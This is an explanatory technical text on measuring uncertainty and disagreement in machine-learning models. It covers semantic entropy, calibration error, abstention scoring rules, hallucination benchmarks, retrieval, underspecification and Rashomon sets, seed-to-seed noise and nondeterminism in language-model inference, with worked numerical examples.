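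If seven of ten answers mean 4 March and the other three mean 14 March, the semantic entropy is 0.88 bits. Ten different dates would give 3.32 bits, the highest value possible with ten answers. Ten wordings of the same date would give zero, but a measure that counted each wording as a separate answer would give 3.32 bits.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks. If we pick one correct and one incorrect answer at random, semantic entropy ranks the correct one as more certain 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy based on wording and 50% for chance. The method can group answers incorrectly, as it did when a model sometimes gave the full launch date of a television service and sometimes only the year. It treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

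The method also works on longer texts that have been split into claims. The researchers took 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its questions.

**Asking for confidence** can detect answers that the model rates as doubtful. A user can ask for a percentage, or a program can prompt the model to judge whether an answer is true and read the probability that the model gives to "true". The percentage may be of little use. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that their stated confidence was nearly always close to the maximum.

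None of these checks can catch an error that the model repeats consistently, because they only compare the model's outputs with each other. Suppose all 100 training documents had wrongly given Anna Berg's birthday as 4 March. The model would probably give that date however the user worded the question, with semantic entropy close to zero and high confidence. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't help with such errors. There is therefore still reason to look up a claim when the model's answers agree, though disagreement is a good reason to look it up sooner.

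### Measuring calibration

To check whether answers with a stated confidence of 90% really are right about 90% of the time, a user needs a set of questions with verified answers. The user records the confidence the model states for each answer, groups answers with similar confidence, and compares each group's average with the share that were right. Here is an invented example with 200 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Number right | Share right | Gap |
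|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–69% | 40 | 60% | 22 | 55% | 5 points |
| 70–89% | 60 | 80% | 39 | 65% | 15 points |
| 90–100% | 100 | 95% | 80 | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each group, which is (40 × 5 + 60 × 15 + 100 × 15) / 200, or 13 points. The model is overconfident in every group, but the 5-point gap in the first group could easily be chance because that group has only 40 answers. In the last group, the 95% range for the share right is roughly 72% to 88%, well below the model's stated confidence of 95%.

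Good calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. If this model gave 70.5% confidence for every answer, its calibration error would be zero, because 141 of the 200 answers are right, but the number wouldn't help anyone find the 59 wrong ones. Moon had a similar problem when training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to give better confidence estimates. Two of the three trained versions gave 29% confidence for about 99% of the answers.

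### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is positive only when the confidence *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points (the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues misprints this as two). With a confidence of 0.6, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it's better to say "I don't know". Under ordinary right-or-wrong marking, the same guess has an expected score of 0.6 and "I don't know" scores zero, so it's better to guess. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial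 credit.

The rule works only when applied to the real chance of being right. In the calibration table, answers with an average stated confidence of 80% were right 65% of the time. At *t* = 0.75 they would score 0.65 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.4 on average, even though their average stated confidence is above the threshold. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, a scoring rule gives a model an incentive to abstain but doesn't ensure that the model estimates its chance of success accurately.

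In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the rule when the prompt states it. They gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But with penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

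They also tried a simple consistency check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. This reduced errors but also the share of questions answered correctly, so right-or-wrong marking would discourage developers from using it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved the score at every penalty.

Smaller open models respond much less to the threshold. In Moon's experiment, the prompt's wording had a far larger effect. At *t* = 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B, given no threshold, tended to answer when its confidence was above about 39%.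 If that confidence were accurate, answering at 39% would make sense only if a wrong answer loses less than about 0.64 points.

A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon used questions with known answers to convert each model's probability of "true" into a more realistic estimate of its chance of being right. A program then released an answer only if that estimate exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the program answered 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. At 0.75, it answered 17%, and 82% were right. But when the conversion was based on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, the program sometimes scored worse than if it had never answered. The questions used for the conversion therefore need to resemble the ones users will ask.

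### How often current models are wrong

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has the newest results on a question set that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. Its questions cover business, law, health, science, the humanities and software, and test what a model can recall from its parameters, without search. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

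Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it got 22% wrong. The remaining 10% were abstentions or partial answers. Similar arithmetic gives the other rows below, which may be off by a point because the published figures are rounded.

| Model and setting | Question set | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | v1.1, late 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
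| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | v1.1, late 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | v1, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | v1, March 2026 | 55% | 22% | 23% |

Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so only rows from the same version are comparable. Within each version, the model with more right answers also made far more errors. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 68 − (3 × 22) = 2 per 100 questions, while Gemini 4 Carbon scores about 45. Someone who checks every answer might prefer Claude Fable 5.1 because it gives more right answers.

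Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't fully correct, including abstentions. The rate is easy to misread. Claude Fable 5.1's is 22/32, or about 69%, but only about 24% of its clearly right or wrong answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score was outside the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

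*KGHaluBench* (2026), an earlier test, shows the same trade-off in smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave acceptable descriptions for 38.8% of the questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and abstained on about 31%, while Gemma hallucinated on 58.7% and abstained on under 3%. Models can also abstain too much. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. These rates come from question sets designed to be difficult, so a user who mostly asks about well-known facts may see far fewer errors. That user can estimate the rate from a record like the museum's.

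### What retrieval repairs and what it doesn't

Many chatbots can now use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches the web or a chosen collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. The model then writes an answer from these passages, ideally with a citation for each claim. This can supply recent or rare facts that the model's parameters don't hold. The owner of the collection can also correct a fact by editing a document, without retraining the model. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* adds that retrieval makes it safer for a medical system to decline to answer when its approved sources contain no evidence.

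A cited answer can still be wrong because of the source or the search. The museum's price list may be out of date, or the program may find a page about another museum with the same name. Some questions have no available answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy will never reach 100% even with search, so a model still needs to be able to abstain.

Other errors happen when the model misuses a good source. Suppose the price list reads "Adults £11. Free on Sundays for local residents." The model might cite the right page and write that entry costs £11 and is free on Sundays, but leave out the residency condition, which matters to a tourist. It might also add the founder's profession from its parameters and cite the price list for the whole sentence, although the list doesn't mention the founder. Artificial Analysis's version of a legal test called Harvey LAB now compares each piece of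 work with the documents supplied for the task. It gives no credit to work that contains a serious hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion.

To check a citation, a reader should find the passage on the cited page and compare its names, dates, numbers and conditions with the claim. If the passage supports the claim, the reader still has to decide whether to trust the page. A tourist can spot the missing condition about residents by reading the price list, but may have to call the museum to find out whether the list is current.

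## Measuring disagreement between equally accurate models

An insurer usually has no record to consult about a new claim, so it has to rely on its classifier, even though another classifier with the same held-out accuracy might give the opposite answer. In the insurance example, the eight rules that fitted the data split evenly on claim 100. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem in trained models in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They called a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. Such models may still behave very differently on other inputs.

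Some failures come from the training data rather than from underspecification. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and a classifier trained on photographs of these lesions can come to depend on the ink. Because the marks predict cancer in the training data, every model with the best possible held-out accuracy will use them, and retraining will reproduce the fault. If the pipeline is underspecified, a retrained model may lack the fault and be just as accurate on held-out data. Retraining a few times therefore helps a developer find out which problem they have.

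### Two worked cases

In the simplest case of underspecification, two features are always equal in the training data, like the two warning signs whose correct combined score was 2. For a claim with both signs, the squared error is (*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> − 2)². Its slope with respect to either weight is 2(*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> − 2), so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step. The sum of the weights moves to 2, but the difference between them keeps its initial value.

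| Starting weights | Final weights | Score with both signs | Score with only the first | Score with only the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and −1 | 2 and 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 and 1 | 0 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Held-out claims from the same source also have both signs or neither, so all three models score them perfectly. If the insurer investigates any claim that scores above 1.5, only the second model leads it to investigate a new claim that has just the first sign. A penalty on squared weights would make the two weights equal whatever weights training starts from, but nothing in the claims supports preferring equal weights. A few labelled claims with only one of the signs would show how much weight each sign should get.

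Genetic data contain many near-duplicates of this kind, because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. Researchers often sort the variants into clusters and keep one from each. D'Amour and colleagues used data from the UK Biobank, a large medical database, to build 1,000 models that predict eye pressure, each with a different selection of variants from the clusters. The models were about equally accurate for held-out British people, who resembled the training group. Their accuracy varied far more for people outside that group, and a model's rank in the first test was only weakly correlated with its rank in the second (0.135).

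The second case is a standard model of an epidemic, which divides a population of *N* people into susceptible (*S*), infected (*I*) and recovered (*R*):

d*S*/d*t* = −β*IS*/*N*

d*I*/d*t* = β*IS*/*N* − *I*/*D*

d*R*/d*t* = *I*/*D*

Here β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and *D* is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so *S*/*N* is close to 1 and the middle equation becomes d*I*/d*t* ≈ (β − 1/*D*) × *I*. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*. Early case counts therefore determine this difference, but not β or *D* individually.

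Two models start with ten infected people in a town of 100,000. The first has β = 1.2 and *D* = 1, so its growth rate is 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 a day. The second has β = 0.25 and *D* = 20, so its growth rate is 0.25 − 0.05, which is also 0.2 a day. After ten days the first model gives 73 infected people and the second gives 74, a difference no real count could detect.

The forecasts separate later. Infections peak when new cases just balance recoveries, which happens once *S*/*N* has fallen to 1/(β*D*). Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives the share of the population infected at that moment:

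peak share = 1 − (1 + ln(β*D*)) / (β*D*)

The product β*D* is the number of people one infected person would infect in a fully susceptible population. It is 1.2 for the first model and 5 for the second, so infections peak at about 1.5% and 48% of the population. In a population of 100,000, a hospital would have to plan for about 1,500 people infected at once under the first model and 48,000 under the second.

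D'Amour and colleagues ran this experiment on simulated data that came from the same equations, so the form of the model was exactly right. They fitted β and *D* to the early infections by gradient descent, and the forecast depended on the starting value of *D*. Two fits that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. Data on how long patients stay infectious would resolve the ambiguity. If doctors find that it is 20 days, that fixes *D*, and the growth rate then gives β. Epidemiologists who advise governments use such evidence, along with surveys of how many people each person meets.

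### The Rashomon set and its measures

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman named this problem the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. According to *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019), Breiman was concerned with explanations. If several models fit equally well but give different accounts of what produced the data, a researcher has no grounds for believing any one of them. Marx and colleagues studied the predictions instead, which matter more to someone whose loan or bail depends on one. They use the term "predictive multiplicity" for conflicting predictions. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) reports that companies that replace one model with another often call the changed predictions "churn".

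The Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose error is no more than a tolerance ε above that of the best one:

error(*f*) ≤ error(best model) + ε

Three measures describe how far the predictions of these models differ.

- **Disagreement rate:** the share of inputs on which two particular models give different answers.
- **Ambiguity:** the share of inputs on which at least two models in the set give different answers.
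- **Discrepancy:** the largest disagreement rate between the model in use (the baseline) and any other single model in the set.

Ambiguity is the number of people whose result depends on which model the developer picked. Discrepancy is the largest number of results that could change if the developer switched to one other equally accurate model. It can never exceed ambiguity, which includes every result that any such model would change.

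Accuracy limits the disagreement rate but leaves a wide range. On a yes/no question, two models give different answers only when exactly one of them is wrong, so

disagreement rate = error of A + error of B − 2 × share that both get wrong

If two models each get 10 of 100 claims wrong, their disagreement rate is 0% when they make the same errors and 20% when their errors don't overlap. We can't tell from their 90% accuracy alone which figure is closer to the actual rate. Similarly, Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy across the whole set of models can't exceed twice the baseline's error plus the tolerance. This limit is 21% for a baseline with 10% error and a tolerance of one percentage point.

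If runs of the same pipeline are calibrated as a group, their average disagreement rate equals their average error. The result is by Jiang and colleagues, and *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) includes a short proof. Calibration here means that among the claims to which a share *q* of the runs answers yes, a share *q* is really fraudulent. Two random runs disagree on such a claim with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). A single run is wrong when it answers yes to an honest claim or no to a fraudulent one, which also has probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Two 90% accurate models from such a pipeline would therefore disagree on about 10% of claims, which is inside the range above.

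Disagreement can be extreme even in a small problem. In an example from Marx and colleagues, 100 cases have two yes/no features, with 25 cases for each combination. The correct answer is yes when exactly one feature is present. A classifier that adds up weights can get at most three of the four combinations right, and there are four ways to do so. All four classifiers are 75% accurate, any two of them disagree on 50 cases, and the ambiguity is 100%.

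### Measuring it on ten claims

To apply these measures, a developer can follow four steps:

1. Retrain the model several times, changing only choices that nobody has a strong reason to make one way or the other.
2. Keep the models whose held-out error is within the tolerance.
3. Compare their answers input by input.
4. Run all of them on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to differ from the training data in a way that matters for use.

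For a neural network, the first step can simply be to change the random seed. That doesn't work for a logistic regression or another model whose loss has a single lowest point, because every run ends at that point. Jordan found almost no variation when he repeatedly trained a linear model on images. The developer of such a model has to vary something else, such as the penalty on the weights or the choice between two similar features.

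Marx and colleagues advise a tolerance wide enough that the set probably includes the model that will do best in use. An accuracy of 90% on 200 held-out claims has a 95% confidence interval of about four points either way, so it would be hard to justify excluding a model that scored 89%.

This example uses four invented models and ten held-out claims. The tolerance is ten percentage points, which is large, but with ten claims a single mistake lowers accuracy by that much.

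| Claim | Correct answer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | no | no | no | no | no |
| 5 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| 6 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 7 | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 8 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| 9 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 10 | no | no | no | no | no |

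A and B each make one mistake, C makes two and D makes three. D's error of 30% exceeds the lowest error by more than the ten-point tolerance, so the developer drops it. A and B disagree on claims 3 and 7 (20%), A and C on claim 9 (10%), and B and C on claims 3, 7 and 9 (30%). With A as the baseline, the discrepancy is 20% and the ambiguity is 30%. Keeping D would have doubled the ambiguity to 60%, so an ambiguity figure is hard to interpret without knowing the tolerance.

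The comparison can also score each claim. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) uses the share of competing models that disagree with the best one, which is one out of two for claim 3 if A is the baseline. Cavus applied this to nine credit datasets, with up to 20 models for each, and kept the models whose ranking score was within 5% of the best. He warns that a lender could exploit such a set by choosing the model that rejects a particular applicant. The lender's overall accuracy would look normal, and an auditor who examined only the chosen model would find nothing wrong with its training.

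When a model returns a risk instead of a yes or no, the developer has to decide how large a difference counts as a conflict. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) sets a minimum change in the risk estimate, such as ten percentage points, and counts the people whose estimate changes by at least that much. It also interprets ambiguity as the share of cases that would go to a person if the insurer didn't decide conflicting cases automatically.

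D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test for the fourth step. A stratified test splits ordinary test data into groups, such as claims from different regions, and scores the model on each group separately. A shifted test uses data from a changed source, such as claims that arrive through a new app. A contrastive test alters one thing in an input and checks whether the answer changes when it shouldn't.

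Suppose investigators label ten claims from the new app, and A gets nine right, C gets eight and B gets five. A and B made the same number of mistakes on the held-out claims, so the insurer had no reason to expect this gap between them. But the gap may be luck. If A and B disagreed on four of the app claims, A might have been right all four times even if the two models are equally good. Two such models would produce a split that one-sided, in favor of either one, one time in eight. The insurer should label more claims before it discards B.

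### Why retraining misses some of the disagreement

Retraining produces only a sample of the Rashomon set, so the true ambiguity may be higher than the ambiguity it finds. Marx and colleagues measured how much retraining can miss, using linear classifiers simple enough for a computer to search the whole set. For discrepancy, they searched for the classifier within the tolerance that agreed least with the baseline. For ambiguity, they took each person in turn, forced the classifier to give that person the opposite of the baseline's answer, and found the lowest error still possible. If that error was within the tolerance, the person's result depended on the choice of model.

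They applied this to data on 5,380 people from the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The best linear classifier had an error of 32.7% on the training data and 33.4% on held-out data. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the discrepancy was 17% and the ambiguity was 44%. When they instead fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties, as a developer might, the discrepancy was only 7% and the ambiguity was 10%.

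For one person whom the baseline predicted would be rearrested, the program found another classifier that predicted the opposite. Its error matched the baseline's to one decimal place on both the training and the held-out data. A developer could choose between such models on other grounds, but more than one may still qualify. When Marx and colleagues looked for the models with the smallest gap in accuracy between African-Americans and other groups, 102 were within one point of the best.

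Across eight datasets on reoffending and missed court dates, ambiguity at the same tolerance ranged from 4% to 53%. Ambiguity can be higher within individual groups. In a dataset on violent rearrests, 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people had a prediction that depended on which model was used. The baselines in this study were wrong about a third of the time, and more accurate classifiers should have less room to disagree. The figures are also worst cases, since a developer is unlikely to choose, for each person, a classifier that reverses their prediction.

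No one can search the full set of equally accurate neural networks, so *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) samples 100 models instead. A developer who finds little disagreement among the sampled models can report that result, but it doesn't rule out conflicting models outside the sample.

### What retraining changed in the 2020 experiments

D'Amour and colleagues tested working deep-learning systems by retraining them with small changes, mostly to the random seed. In their largest image experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The copies differed only in their seeds. Their average accuracy on ordinary ImageNet test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points.

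Despite these nearly identical scores, two copies disagreed on 16.0% of the images on average. They disagreed on 50.9% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in more varied positions and settings. That is about double the 24.5% rate on ImageNet images from the 113 categories the two datasets share, which is a fairer baseline than the rate across all ImageNet categories.

The models also made many more mistakes on ObjectNet, which accounts for much of the increase in disagreement. On ImageNet they were wrong 24.1% of the time and disagreed on 16.0% of images, a ratio of 0.66. On ObjectNet they were wrong 74.1% of the time and disagreed on 50.9%, a ratio of 0.69. The disagreement rate alone doesn't show that any model was better than another with unusual photographs.

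A test with damaged images gives better evidence for that. When the researchers heavily pixelated the ImageNet photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and its standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about 20 times the spread on clean images. A copy's accuracy on clean images was a poor guide to its accuracy on pixelated ones. A larger model, which other researchers had pretrained on 300 million images, was more stable, but its fine-tuned copies still disagreed on 6.4% of ImageNet images, where they were 86.2% accurate, and on 25.3% of ObjectNet images.

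One experiment tested ten versions of a classifier that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the versions differed only in their random starting weights for fine-tuning. Their scores varied more on photographs from a fifth type of camera than on the standard test set. In a detailed comparison of two versions, the relationship between confidence and accuracy was much the same in both for the four familiar camera types, but differed clearly between them for the fifth. A clinic that bought a new type of camera could therefore find that a stated risk of 30% means something different depending on the classifier's random starting weights.

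The researchers also pretrained BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times per task. In one task, the model rates how similar two sentences are. To test for gender stereotypes, they compared its similarity rating for "a doctor is walking" and "a woman is walking" with its rating for "a doctor is walking" and "a man is walking". They repeated this for many professions and correlated the differences in ratings with the share of women in each profession in the United States. A model that ignored gender would show no correlation.

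| Task | Score on the ordinary test | Correlation with the share of women |
|---|---|---|
| Rating sentence similarity | 0.87 to 0.90 (correlation with human ratings) | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 96.0% to 96.5% (accuracy) | 0.26 to 0.51 |

Earlier work had found correlations from 0.31 to 0.55 on the pronoun task when comparing different types of model, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the design. Models with stronger stereotypes were hardly any more accurate (the rank correlations were 0.21 and 0.08), so a less stereotyped model need not be less accurate. But the ordinary test won't identify it, so developers have to run the stress test on the particular model they intend to release.

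### How much of the variation is test-set noise

Jordan argues mainly that people read too much into differences in accuracy between runs. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.42%, and the best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. To test whether the higher-scoring runs were really better, he split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points above average on the second.

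The reason is that the runs made nearly independent mistakes. One difficult image was classified correctly by 36.2% of runs and another by 60.7%. If these results were independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Jordan calculated that independent mistakes on all 10,000 images would give accuracy a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the observed value was 0.149. Subtracting the squares of these values and taking the square root leaves a standard deviation of about 0.03 points for real differences between runs on new images from the same source.

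The insurer can see the same effect with 200 held-out claims. If two equally good classifiers disagree on 20 of them, exactly one is right on each, and luck determines which. The difference in their numbers of correct answers then behaves like heads minus tails in 20 coin tosses, with a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 claims. That is 2.2 percentage points, so the two equally good classifiers could easily score 88% and 91%. For a single run, Jordan's formula gives a variance of error/(2*n*). With 10% error and *n* = 200, the standard deviation is 1.6 points, and multiplying by √2 for the difference between two runs gives the same 2.2 points.

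This is a strong objection to picking the best of several seeds or claiming that one method beats another by a point. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), for example, describes a competition entry whose error with the original seed fell from 4.9% to 3.5% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 3,000 items. This looked like a benefit of more data, but with three fresh seeds at each size, the average error stayed at about 4%.

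Jordan's argument also complicates a warning about medical imaging. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated methods whose scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of one point. The difference between two methods then has a standard deviation of 1.4 points from the seeds alone. If one method leads by one point, there is about a 24% chance that the other is better on average, however large the test set is.

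But that one-point figure came from studies with only 16 to 188 test images. For a yes/no classifier with 10% error and 100 test images, Jordan's formula predicts a spread of 2.2 points even if all the runs are equally good. The simulation may therefore have counted some test-set noise twice, although this comparison is rough because the simulation also used scores other than accuracy. Sanchez and colleagues accept that their results may overstate the problem for large test sets. Their call to account explicitly for variation between training runs when validating medical imaging systems still seems sensible, especially when two methods differ only slightly.

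D'Amour and colleagues had already checked some of their own results for noise of this kind. They compared the variation in accuracy among the 50 ResNet-50 copies with the variation expected if mistakes fell at random among them. The variation on ImageNet was consistent with chance (*p* = 0.203), but the variation on ObjectNet was much larger than chance would explain (*p* = 0.002). In a study of skin photographs, chance could explain most of the differences between the versions' accuracy on particular skin types, and the evidence that the one exception was a real difference was modest.

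Jordan's objection applies more strongly to the retina result than to the others. Only 287 images came from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test set, and scores vary more on a smaller set even when the models are equally good. The researchers ran a statistical test to allow for the difference in size and still found more variation with the new camera. But they used only ten models and one new camera, so the result supports testing each new camera better than it estimates how much the scores will vary.

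Jordan's experiments support the finding that models differ more on unfamiliar inputs. He trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet and removed the test-set noise from the results. The remaining standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet images and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same categories. This is the closest experiment to a repeat of the 2020 one, with 20 times as many copies and a better way of separating noise from real differences. Jordan doesn't know why the differences grow.

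Jordan also found real differences after fine-tuning the large version of BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of accuracy was 2.24 points, and removing noise reduced it only to 2.08. For the smaller version of BERT, removing noise reduced it from 0.80 to 0.21 points. Jordan's *Calibrated Chaos* (2023), the first version of the paper, described variation between runs as "Harmless and Inevitable" in its subtitle. "Harmless" is fair for the average accuracy of a fully trained image classifier on familiar images, but not for unstable fine-tuning or unfamiliar inputs.

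The argument also doesn't remove disagreement about individual cases. Two equally accurate models give different answers to the same person because they make mistakes independently. Two versions of the ImageEval model had the same error of 3.9% but disagreed on 17 test items. If someone's claim were one of those items, the result would depend on which version was used, even though the two are equally good on average.

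Recent work on language models gives mixed evidence on how much the random seed matters. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes an earlier study that pretrained the Pythia models repeatedly with different seeds. Most runs developed in much the same way, but a few were clear outliers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports fine-tuning the same model with only the seed changed and testing it on the same 1,000 questions. The scores varied by roughly twice the ±3.4 points its authors would expect from the choice of questions. Independent mistakes on 1,000 questions could produce a 95% range of at most about ±3 points, so these runs probably differed in quality.

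Chatbots add another source of noise, because one saved model can give different answers when it samples its text. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) labeled problems by difficulty, based on how often a model solved them in 32 attempts. Of the problems that got a given label in at least one of two training runs, 24.9% got it in only one. When the same saved model made two sets of attempts, the figure was 20.2%, or about 81% as much. Anyone comparing two chatbots should therefore first run each one twice on the same questions, and count only the disagreement beyond what each model shows with itself as a difference between the models.

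## Tracing a disagreement to the training choice that caused it

Running each chatbot twice shows how much of their disagreement exceeds the variation between runs of the same chatbot, but not why they disagree. The two may differ in training text, design, random seed and post-training, and the software that runs them can add further differences. The software is worth checking first because that needs no retraining. A developer who has the data and code can then change one training choice at a time and see whether the disagreement appears.

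### Causes outside the parameters

The full prompt is the easiest thing to check. A chatbot service may add instructions, today's date or retrieved documents to a user's question, so two models can receive different text even when the user types the same words. Sending both models the same complete text through their programming interfaces, with search turned off, removes most of this difference. For a classifier, the equivalent is to check the preprocessing and the decision threshold.

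Sampling can also make identical models disagree. The model that gives Anna Berg's birthday as 4 March 70% of the time and 14 March 30% of the time will give different dates on two runs 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If another model gives those dates 30% and 70% of the time, one run of each model will give different dates 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Only 16 of those 58 percentage points reflect a difference between the models, because two runs of the same model already differ 42% of the time.

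Even at a temperature of zero, where the program always picks the most probable token, the same prompt often produces different outputs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a program keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, so adding 4 three times in a row has no effect. But if the program adds the three fours first, it gets 1,000 + 12, which rounds to 1,010. The paper gives an example of eight numbers that produce 102 different sums depending on the order, all extremely close to the true sum of zero.

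When a language model runs on a server, the order of addition changes with the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. When there are many requests, each core of the graphics processor can do all the adding for its own share of them. When there are few, the program may split one sum among several cores to keep them busy. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which a user can't see, so the same prompt may get a different answer an hour later. Thinking Machines Lab rejects a common explanation for language models, that the cores finish in a different order each time, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same processor gives exactly the same result.

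These rounding differences are tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one the model picks. The model continues from that token, so the rest of the answer can change too. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by a company that sells code-editing software, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. The fix is to make the program add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A forum summary with the same title reports that this produced a single output, but that one task took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same fix to SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models.

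Low numerical precision can also create ties. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, representable numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Token scores of 20.03 and 20.05 therefore both round to 20, and an arbitrary rule breaks the tie. In 32-bit precision, the token scoring 20.05 is selected. Someone comparing two open models should therefore run both at the same precision, with the same software and hardware, one request at a time. For a model behind a commercial service, repeating each question may be the only option.

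### Changing one training choice at a time

Suppose an insurer's old classifier answers no to a claim and its new one answers yes. The old one trained on claims from 2024 with a weak penalty on the weights, while the new one trained on claims from 2025 with a strong penalty. Either change could be responsible, so the insurer trains two more models that mix the old and new choices. Their answers separate four explanations:

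| Claims | Penalty | Only the claims matter | Only the penalty matters | Both changes are needed | Either change is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | weak | no | no | no | no |
| 2025 | weak | yes | no | no | yes |
| 2024 | strong | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2025 | strong | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A new seed might also change the answer, so one run of each version isn't enough. The insurer could train the old and new versions with five seeds each, which gives ten pairs of models within each version and 25 pairs with one model from each. If pairs within a version disagree on 8% of claims and pairs across versions disagree on 15%, the change in training adds about seven percentage points to the disagreement that seeds alone cause. If both figures are 8%, the insurer has no evidence that the change matters.

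### Starting weights, data order and dropout

A random seed usually controls several things at once. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) varied three of them separately: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and which parts of the network dropout switched off. They trained 100 models for each source of randomness and another 100 with all three varied together. They repeated this for each combination of five datasets and four batch sizes, training 8,000 models in all.

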